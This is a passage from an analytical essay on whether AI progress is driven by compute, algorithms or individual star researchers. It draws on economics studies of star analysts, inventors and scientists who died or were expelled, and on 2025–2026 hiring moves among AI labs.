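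They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks in common use before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. When projected to 2023 levels of compute, the improvements the team could account for were worth a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

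This finding supports the compute view, because the Transformer would have been a much smaller advance if nobody had bought the chips to exploit it. It supports the case for individuals about as much, because two papers with thirty authors between them account for nearly all of the reconstructed gain. Almost nobody would be hard to replace if progress came from thousands of small improvements, but when it comes from two large ones, the importance of individuals depends heavily on how long others would have taken to find them.

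The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the projection extrapolates far beyond them, across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Its best guess is that all software improvements together, including data, cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with a plausible range of two- to fiftyfold. Gundlach's later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. If both figures are about right, most of the gain comes from better data, from scale, or from training after the main run.

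Training compute doesn't explain everything either. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. Preparing data takes a lot of labour and money, and isn't well described as either a lone inventor's work or an increase in computing power.

### Can talent make up for a tenfold gap?

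Labs with good researchers but few chips offer another test. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and American export controls limit the chips such labs can buy. Epoch AI considers three ways for them to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

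Scarcity does encourage invention, because a lab short of compute has reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has produced several respected methods. But richer labs can run more experiments, which use most of their research compute. They also pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

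Copying goes in both directions, since rich labs read poor labs' papers and hire their staff. It also takes time, because a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep making progress during those months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

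Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, favors the poorer lab more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as much text. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the paper's efficiency gains, and guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The essay concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who competes at the frontier, though its author admits that the evidence is limited.

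The companies with the most compute also have the best-paid researchers, so no one can tell from their record of invention which of the two was responsible. Compute alone is not enough. Meta had plenty of it when its Llama 4 model got a poor reception, and Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although it had the advantage of coming later.

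A shortage of compute may also delay a lab more than stop it. *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, so an efficient lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster decline, which would shorten the wait to about seven months. That estimate tracks the most efficient model at each level of capability, so it applies to the best follower rather than the typical one. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth between seven months and a year, a researcher whose insight puts her lab six months ahead is worth a large part of that advantage. The compute view therefore holds only if such researchers are rare or their insights leak quickly.

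### Exchanging researchers for chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If labs respond by raising their compute per researcher by more than 1%, σ is above one and the inputs are substitutes; if by less, σ is below one and they are complements. If σ is zero, labs need the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

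The difference is large in practice. If a lab where researchers and compute matter equally at the start gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips, its research effort rises 4.6-fold when σ is 2.6, but only 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, no number of added researchers could more than double the original effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Their basic equation, which assumes that labs keep their costs as low as they can, is:

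ln(compute / researchers) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs increased their compute per researcher by an even larger factor than the relative price fell. This suggests that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

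They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, which become more expensive to run as frontier models grow. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements. The two results conflict because a unit of arithmetic became much cheaper in those years, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout, which looks like substitution if compute was getting cheaper, but like a bottleneck if the compute needed for useful experiments was getting more expensive.

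The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each lab used for research, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second equation also uses training compute to help predict research compute per researcher, though research compute is just a third of training compute. This made a close fit almost guaranteed and a σ near zero fairly likely, whatever the labs had really done.

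Even the one-third figure may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote that review, which calls their findings inconclusive. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still described strong complementarity as possible.

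Labs could investigate how much their progress depends on researchers and how much on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute teams get, which would be expensive, or running the same experiment with AI systems in place of the human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

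Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates treat all employees as equally able. If σ is low, a hundred more ordinary researchers would soon run out of chips, and so would a star who only wrote code faster, but a star with better research taste would still be worth hiring.

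## The case that teams and organisations matter more than individuals

Hiring a star for her research taste works only if she is as good at the new lab as she was at the old one. On the third view of what drives AI, much of what looks like her ability comes from her surroundings. These include colleagues who catch her mistakes, software for running experiments, data that took years to collect, and routines for deciding which ideas get chips. All of that stays behind when she leaves. If so, a lab could lose a famous researcher without slowing down, and a rival could gain little even by hiring a dozen.

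Suppose a researcher's output is 100, of which 60 comes from her own ability, 25 from her lab's tools and routines, and 15 from working with people she knows well. The 15 is team-specific capital, meaning productivity that exists only while particular people work together. If she moves alone to an equally good lab, she loses the 15 at once, and most of the 25 until she learns how things work there, so her new employer may get 65 after paying for 100. She keeps the 15 if her closest colleagues move with her. If the new lab is much better equipped, its tools may make up for what she lost.

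### Star analysts who changed banks

These numbers are invented, but *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found much the same pattern among star securities analysts on Wall Street. Securities analysts research companies and advise investors on their shares and bonds. The data, described in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), cover 1,052 stars at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if professional investors voted them into the top four for an industry in the magazine *Institutional Investor*. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list in 1996.

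Analysts who switch banks usually cover the same industry for the same clients, and most stay in New York, so the employer is the main thing that changes. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

The rankings suggest that analysts' performance suffered when they changed banks. In the year after a move, 46% did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The fall was largest for analysts who moved alone or to a bank with fewer resources. One who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. For analysts who moved between equally capable banks, the fall lasted only two years. Those who moved to a better-equipped bank, or who brought colleagues with them, showed no significant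 decline.

All these analysts chose to move, and some may have left at their peak. Investors also voted partly on service and responsiveness, so an analyst at a bank with a weaker sales force could lose votes without doing worse research. If resources matter so much, it is a little odd that analysts who moved to better-equipped banks did no better than before, though this may be partly because an analyst who already ranks first can't rise any further.

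A bank's share price fell by 0.74% on average when it announced a star hire, and fell further when the star came from a better-equipped rival. About 65% of the hired stars left within five years. A researcher moving between OpenAI and Anthropic is more like an analyst moving between two big banks, so the study's results suggest a dip in performance lasting about two years. That is a long time in AI, and some of Meta's recruits left well before then.

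Groysberg and colleagues cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. The institution's share is probably smaller in AI. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute efficiency of models varied 41-fold even after accounting for the company that made them, though some of that variation may arise because companies build models for different purposes.

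A firm can still lose a lot when its stars leave. A legal settlement barred twelve large banks from tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue, and many stars then left the business. According to *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* (2015), a Wharton School paper, the banks lost market share in issuing new shares for companies because of these departures, and they lost more where the stars had been better. This is stronger evidence than ordinary job moves because a legal change drove the analysts out. But market share that one bank loses goes to other banks, so the stars affected which bank got the business and not necessarily how much business there was.

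### Inventors who lost a partner

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied early deaths to avoid the problem that people choose their moves. In patent and tax records covering American inventors from 1996 to 2012, they found 4,714 who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor who was born in the same year and had as many patent applications at the time of the death. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. The two groups' earnings and patents had followed similar paths until the death.

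Eight years after a co-inventor's death, the survivors earned about $7,000 (4%) a year less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. Each inventor who died left about three co-inventors in the sample, so the survivors' combined loss was nearly half of one co-inventor's output, in addition to the work the dead inventor would have done.

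Jaravel and colleagues had several reasons for attributing the loss to team-specific capital:

- If the death had disrupted the whole firm, other colleagues would have suffered too. Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead person did no worse, and even patented slightly more.
- The loss was about as large when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company, so it didn't depend on sharing an employer.
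- Most of the loss was in joint work. The survivors' patents fell by about 9% in all, but those they produced without the dead partner fell by only about 3%.
- The loss grew by about the same amount with each year since the pair's first joint patent. Four extra years added about as much as the average loss.

The three economists also checked whether survivors could make up for the loss by finding a new partner. Those who worked near many similar inventors found one faster but lost just as much. This suggests that partners become valuable to each other over years of working together, and that a lab can't replace one by hiring someone with the right skills.

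The two studies support different parts of the view. The employer mattered a great deal for the analysts but hardly at all for the inventors, for whom the partner mattered. The loss of an inventor did not harm other colleagues, which also suggests that a company can lose one inventor without slowing down much outside that person's team.

These were mostly ordinary inventors, though, averaging 2.5 patent applications each. Even within teams, some people are much harder to replace than others. The effect on co-inventors was much larger when the dead inventor had been in the top 2% by citations. Survivors also tended to lose more when the dead partner had earned more, and losing a partner who earned much less had no clear effect.

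### What Meta's hiring drive bought

In 1987 the investment bank Prudential Securities set out to become one of the best in the United States within four years. Groysberg and colleagues report that it hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months, soon lost money, and fired a quarter of the stars. Meta's 2025 hiring drive cost far more but has gone better so far.

The new unit's first Muse Spark model came out around April 2026, and the fourth, Muse Spark 1.3, on September 2. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3, then open only to Meta's partners, ranked behind just two Claude models on a closely watched index that combines many benchmarks. Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

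Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives Muse Wonder Full a score of 56 on the same index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. Meta followed in November with Muse Ember, which *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta, 2026) presents as a model for work that AI agents repeat all day. Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index's scale seems to have changed during the autumn, so the rankings are a better guide than the scores.

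Meta went from a disappointing Llama 4 to third place about fourteen months after it announced the new unit. This is evidence against the view that a company can hire many stars and gain little. The improvement also came sooner than the two-year dip among analysts would suggest, perhaps because most of the recruits in Zuckerberg's memo came from OpenAI and some may already have worked together.

It is unclear how much of the recovery the recruits caused. Meta also plans to spend over $600 billion on AI in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). If compute matters as much as the last section's evidence suggests, that kind of spending would have improved Meta's models whoever built them, and some rebound from Llama 4 was likely anyway.

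The unit's membership also kept changing. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch had put off leaving until Muse was out. He may have stayed because the project needed him, or just because he wanted to see it finished. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports that Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta in August after a few months back at OpenAI.

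### Thinking Machines after its co-founders left

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch, on July 15, 2026, after losing Tulloch, Metz and Barret Zoph. Anyone can download and modify the model, which has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and said it had built the model for businesses to adapt. 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* reports that Inkling performed worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models and some Chinese ones.

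Thinking Machines, a young company, was evidently able to train a very large model, Inkling, despite losing three co-founders. However, 董 reports that Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and that Thinking Machines refined the model with data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Published methods and other companies' models may have made up for some of the missing expertise. If so, the example supports the shared-ideas view as much as the view that organisations matter.

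Inkling would probably have trailed Muse even if every Thinking Machines founder had stayed, because Meta's spending plan is about 300 times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines had raised. Thinking Machines was also aiming at a different market. For both reasons, the comparison is weak evidence that Meta did well because it gained stars or that Thinking Machines fell behind because it lost them.

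Measuring what Meta's recruits added would require knowing how Meta would have done with the same chips and its old staff. The closest practical comparison would be with a lab that had a similar slump and budget but hired nobody famous, and there are too few frontier labs to find a close match. Thinking Machines should instead be compared with a startup that had similar funding and plans but kept its founders.

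### Hiring the whole team

People who think individuals set the course can reply that teams form around particular people. A respected researcher attracts colleagues, decides who should work together, and may set habits that last after she leaves. Even if her team slows by only 5% when she leaves in its fifth year, it might never have existed without her. Studies of departures and deaths miss this contribution because they begin when the team already exists.

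A rival can also hire the team along with its leader. The analysts who moved with colleagues kept up their performance. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employers went bankrupt. But former collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. Bankruptcy forces people out whether or not they want to leave, so this is better evidence than ordinary job moves. Even so, new employers may have hired the most promising teams together.

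Moving a team doesn't guarantee success. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest, the American arm of a British bank. Groysberg and colleagues write that most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there.

Meta had a similar failure with Virtue AI, an AI safety startup. In late June 2026 it hired the co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo along with other staff, and about three months later it dismissed them, according to the Korean report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026). Meta blamed a clash of working styles. Its spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Three months is too short to judge anyone's research, so the problem was more likely how the team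 fitted into Meta than the team's quality.

AI companies can also hire a startup's team without buying the startup. The larger company pays to license the startup's technology, and the founders and selected researchers take jobs there. The fee gives the startup's investors a return, and the startup carries on with its remaining staff. The licence matters because the startup owns the code and methods, and the recruits could not safely keep using them without permission. Such a deal can be quicker than a takeover, although competition authorities may still treat it as a merger.

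A deal like this gives the buyer the researchers' ability, their experience of working together and some of their old tools, while the buyer supplies the chips. Microsoft used one in 2024 to hire most of the staff of the startup Inflection, and Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI later that year. Google's price covered the technology and part of the team as well as Noam Shazeer, so it does not show what he was worth alone. Shazeer later left for OpenAI, but several other senior people left or changed jobs within the next two months, so it is hard to tell from his departure how much Google had bought besides him.

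## What happens when star scientists die, are expelled or arrive

Deaths and expulsions give clearer evidence of a scientist's influence than departures like Shazeer's, because the scientists did not choose to leave. If a scientist dies suddenly and the collaborators then do worse than similar people whose collaborators lived, the death very probably caused the difference. Economists use such events to measure spillovers, the benefits people get from someone else's knowledge without paying for it.

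### Coauthors who lost a star

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their citations, funding, patents or honors. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. On average, they died at 57, had published 139 papers and had worked with 47 coauthors who held posts at American medical schools.

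The three economists matched nearly all of the 5,267 coauthors to coauthors of stars who had not died. The two coauthors in each pair were at similar career stages, had published at a similar rate, and had worked with their stars about as often and as recently. The economists measured how many papers each coauthor published per year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

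After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group, or about 5% excluding all papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output showed no sign of recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant. As a check, they assigned invented death dates to the living stars and found no effect on those stars' coauthors.

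A 5% loss is small for any one coauthor, but across 47 coauthors it adds up to the output of about two and a half of them, in addition to whatever the star would have produced.

Few of these coauthors were in the middle of a project with the star. Most had written only one or two papers together, and their last joint paper was nine years old on average. By contrast, when inventors lost a partner, most of their loss was in joint work. Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Neither former students nor coauthors of stars with links to federal grant panels did worse than other coauthors. So the stars probably did more for their coauthors than help them get money.

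Coauthors lost more output if they worked on the same problems as the star. Azoulay and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing the subject keywords on each coauthor's papers with those on the star's. Their regression coefficients imply that the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, while the rest lost about 6%. (The paper's text gives 12.2% for the first group, which appears to be only the extra loss.) Coauthors also lost about 11% when the star ranked in the top quarter of the elite by citations, and about 3% otherwise. Both comparisons are imprecise, and the one based on citations falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

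The coauthors in this study were established faculty, and many ran their own laboratories, so it shows little about how much students depend on a star. It also can't show what a star contributed to a field while alive.

### Helpful stars and merely productive ones

The average loss may be small partly because some stars do little for other people. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died. He measured the immunologists' productivity by their publications and citations, and their helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked them in the acknowledgments of papers. Some were both highly productive and highly helpful, some were only one, and some were neither. Oettl used the coauthors of those who were neither as the comparison group.

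Relative to that group, the quality-weighted output of coauthors fell by 16% after the death of a scientist who was both productive and helpful, and by 14% after the death of one who was helpful but only average in productivity. Oettl found no distinct change when the scientist had been productive but not especially helpful. Coauthors of helpful scientists published as many papers as before, but in less influential journals. The decline was largest when the scientist had given comments, criticism or advice. Help with materials and technical work mattered less, presumably because a coauthor can get a cell line or a laboratory test from someone else.

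Oettl speculates in a Georgia Tech announcement that the death of a productive but less helpful scientist may even free up some of that scientist's coauthors' time. This is only a guess, since dividing 149 scientists into four types leaves few of each. Acknowledgments are also an imperfect measure of help, because authors may thank eminent people partly to impress reviewers.

Even so, 16% and 14% are close enough that ranking researchers by their visible output could mislead. If AI research is similar, losing a little-known colleague who reads everyone's plans and spots the flaws could hurt a lab most.

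The citation result in *Superstar Extinction*, that coauthors lost more when the star was more eminent, seems to contradict Oettl. Both findings can be true if eminent scientists tend to be generous with advice or are asked for it more often.

### Newcomers who enter after a death

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied everyone who worked on a dead star scientist's topics, not only the star's coauthors. The title comes from a remark usually credited to the physicist Max Planck, who thought new truths win because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them.

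The study covers 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, 41% of them suddenly and 51% after a long illness. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, the three economists used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same topic, whoever wrote them, and treated each resulting cluster as a subfield. They compared the 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 built the same way around similar papers, from the same journals and years, by stars who lived. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

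After the star's death, past collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the others' gain outweighed the loss. Total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The additional papers were disproportionately influential, as the number of highly cited papers rose most while the number of little-cited ones fell slightly. Most came from researchers who had hardly worked in the subfield before. These researchers took on its central questions, but they cited newer research and mostly did not build on the star's own papers.

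Stars do not seem to have deliberately blocked outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on federal funding panels and only three edited journals. Newcomers mostly entered subfields whose star had been especially accomplished, so the economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Entry seemed weaker where the star's collaborators held influential positions or the subfield's researchers formed a tight group. Most of these differences are not statistically significant, and they are correlations, since the deaths did not determine which subfields had these features.

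A star can therefore keep a field from changing direction without trying to. But the field would not necessarily have been better off without the star. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The subfields that grew most had been led by stars who were already losing momentum. Azoulay and colleagues also note that a dominant leader may help a young field by keeping its members on shared methods.

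The results count against the idea that research on a topic stalls without its leading figure, since other scientists filled the gap within about five years. But half of these stars were over 61 when they died, and most had presumably already made their best-known discoveries. We therefore can't tell from these deaths how much longer other scientists would have taken to make those discoveries.

### Germany's expelled scientists

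In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. Those 41 had produced 47% of the group's output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and Berlin lost five of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

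Because the expulsions hit departments unevenly, the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare those that lost scientists with those that did not. In *Quality Matters* (2010), he followed 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. Some departments lost professors who were weaker than their colleagues, so their average quality rose even as they shrank. This helped him separate the effect of worse teachers from the effect of fewer teachers.

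An increase of one standard deviation in a department's quality (a large but not extreme difference between departments) made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, which 24% of all students did. It also made a student 10 points more likely to become a full professor, which 19% did, and raised lifetime citations by 6.3, where the average was 11. These effects are much larger than the 5 to 8% loss among established coauthors.

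These effects also come from the quality of a whole department, which one star can only partly change. Some of the effect on careers was probably a transfer between students, because a university chair that one graduate missed could go to another. This is less of a problem for publications, though space in top journals is also limited.

Waldinger got a very different result for colleagues. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts and found no sign that they became less productive when their departments lost people, even very good scientists. His 2009 draft of the study did report a strong effect among coauthors, which fits the American evidence that working together matters more than sharing a building.

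His result for colleagues may not hold everywhere. *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, by Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, found that researchers in France do affect their peers. The study used a national contest that helps determine where academics work, so its evidence, like his, doesn't depend on researchers freely choosing their location.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) later compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings to wartime bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, with lasting effects, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment temporarily lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. Losing star scientists was especially harmful.

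Losing a tenth of the staff therefore mattered about four times as much as losing a tenth of the buildings. This is little help in deciding which to spend money on, because the two may not cost the same. It is even less help in judging the value of chips, because a mathematician can still write proofs without an office, but nobody can train a large model without a data centre. The two losses are also usually harder to separate in modern wars. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most prolific had begun publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22% of top universities had suffered physical damage.

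### What a department gains when a star arrives

If the colleagues who stayed in the German departments worked as well as before, it is not obvious why a department's losses should last once it can hire again. Recruitment is a likely explanation, because a department that has lost its best people may attract weaker replacements. Researchers can study the same process in reverse by looking at what happens when stars arrive.

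*Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014) covers 255 university departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008. It compares those that hired a star with those that did not, before and after the star arrived. Output, weighted by citations, rose by 54% after an arrival. The rise was 48% without the star's own papers, and 26% after also accounting for the department's growth in size. The gain had not faded eight years later.

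Scientists already in the department produced no more on average after the star arrived. Those who worked on topics related to the star's produced 49% more, mostly through collaboration with the star. Those who worked on unrelated topics seem to have produced less, perhaps because money and posts went to the star's area, but this fall is not statistically significant.

The larger change was in the quality of the department's next recruits, which rose by 68% as measured by their past publications and citations. It rose by 434% among recruits in the star's own area, and by 48% even among those in unrelated areas. How much the star collaborated with colleagues made less difference to recruitment, so a star can attract good people without doing much for them afterwards.

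Unlike deaths and expulsions, these moves were choices, so Agrawal and colleagues made several checks:

- Output had not been rising faster in the departments before the star came, as it would have if stars had picked departments that were already on the rise.
- The gain did not seem to come from a wider expansion of the university, since changes in other departments, including mathematics and psychology, did not account for it.
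- They also predicted arrivals from the number of stars elsewhere who seemed likely to move to a department, given their career stage and past links to its region. This number should affect a department's chance of hiring a star without otherwise affecting its output, and the main results held up.

Even so, a university could decide to build up evolutionary biology and hire a star and several other good people as part of one plan. The star would then look more important to recruitment than she was, so the 48% is best read as an upper estimate of what a star adds.

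Gains were larger at lower-ranked departments, where the star made up more of the department's expertise. A lab in Meta's position in mid-2025 might therefore gain more from a famous hire than the leading lab would, especially if it had money to keep hiring.

### Who depends on a star

The results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Scientists gain little just from having an office near a star's. Those who work with the star on similar problems gain more. They include Waldinger's coauthors, the American coauthors with overlapping topics, and the related colleagues in evolutionary biology. Students gain a great deal from good teachers, probably because they are still learning which problems to choose and how to attack them. Outsiders with different ideas may do better in a field after its star has gone.

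Recruitment can have the largest effect on a department, but it adds much less to science as a whole, because other universities lose the better recruits that a star attracts. If a lab's output rose by 48% because excellent researchers joined it from three rivals, much of that gain would be the rivals' loss. The field would gain only if the researchers did better work together than they had apart.

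These studies measure how much other people's work changes when a star disappears or arrives, not the star's counterfactual advance directly. For an established scientist, the change is a few percent for the typical coauthor and somewhere between a loss and a small gain for the subfield. At least in ordinary biomedical research, this is hard to reconcile with the strong view that a few people set the course. It is compatible with a weaker one, that a few people greatly influence what others work on and where they do it.

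### From university science to frontier labs

AI companies compete hardest for a far smaller group of researchers than the top 5% of life scientists. Since coauthors lost more when the star was more heavily cited, the 5 to 8% estimate is probably too low for the most exceptional AI researchers. AI stars are also often younger than the scientists in these studies, and most of the change in subfields followed deaths at younger ages.

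Large AI teams reduce the average loss per colleague when a star leaves, because people have others to turn to for advice, but they may still increase the total loss. If 47 coauthors each become 5% less productive, the loss is equivalent to about 2.4 people. If 1,000 researchers at a lab each become 1% less productive, it is equivalent to ten. A loss that broad is most plausible when the star decides what goes into the largest training runs, since one poor decision there can waste months of everyone's work.

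Shared compute should reduce the harm when a star leaves a lab, because her colleagues can start using her chips at once. It should also reduce the benefit when a star arrives, because any chips the new star receives are taken from someone else's experiments. If an arrival causes a decline among unrelated colleagues, as it may in evolutionary biology, that decline would be larger at a frontier lab.

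Shared compute gives a star more power over a lab's direction. Hardly any of the 452 life scientists whose deaths Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied had a formal role in deciding who got federal grants, but a head of research at a lab can refuse chips to an idea she dislikes. A change of leader could therefore redirect the lab's work faster than a death redirected a subfield. The new direction would also be less likely to come from outsiders. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expect that where research needs costly, specialised equipment, the rules for using it will favor insiders as successors. Their closest test was on subfields with many clinical trials, which need large organisations. The effects there were about the same size as elsewhere, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. They also regard industrial research as an open question, because companies choose problems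 partly by what the market rewards. A star controls only her own company's chips, however, so people with a rejected idea can take it to another lab.

Perhaps the biggest difference from academia is that a star who leaves an AI lab usually joins a competitor. An academic who changes universities can keep advising former coauthors, which may be why distance mattered so little in *Superstar Extinction*, but a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI can't discuss her new work with people at Google. For her old colleagues, her departure is a little like a death, so estimates from deaths are a better guide to what they lose than estimates from academic moves would be.

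Those estimates are much too high for the field as a whole, however, because she is still working. Suppose she adds one month of progress a year to whichever lab employs her. After a year, her move has changed the gap between the two labs by two months, because her old lab has lost a month and her new lab has gained one, but the frontier has advanced at about the same speed as before.

When a researcher leaves an AI company, the company keeps her code, documents and experimental results, which should soften its loss, but outsiders cannot read them. In the life sciences, newcomers could enter a dead star's field because the important results were in journals. If the equivalent results in AI are secret, other labs will take longer to replace a star's work, so the field would lose more if she stopped working altogether.

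Evidence from the First World War suggests that access to recent research matters a great deal. The war and the later boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies cut scientists off from recent work abroad. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading foreign work with those who had relied on leading work from home, and concluded that the break reduced both basic science and its use in new technology. A star at a secretive lab therefore probably helps the field less, and her employer's lead more, than an equally good scientist who publishes.

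The timing of the coauthors' losses is harder to apply to AI. Those losses took three or four years to become clear, whereas AI labs replace their best models within months. An AI lab may use up a departed researcher's last ideas sooner, but a successor may also learn the job sooner. Either way, Google's results in the first few months after June 2026 are a poor measure of what it lost when Shazeer and Jumper left, because the models it released in that period will have depended heavily on earlier work.

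The large effects on students may matter most at universities. Frontier labs mainly hire people whom universities have already trained, so losing a star should harm a lab's junior staff less than the expulsions harmed German doctoral students. Universities are more exposed when companies hire their best professors, but the harm is likely to be smaller than in Germany because students today can usually find another good supervisor, which was much harder at Göttingen in 1934. The harm would also be slow to reach frontier labs, because a student who gets worse training this year may not join one until the 2030s.

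## How much better the best AI researchers are, and whether AI is catching up

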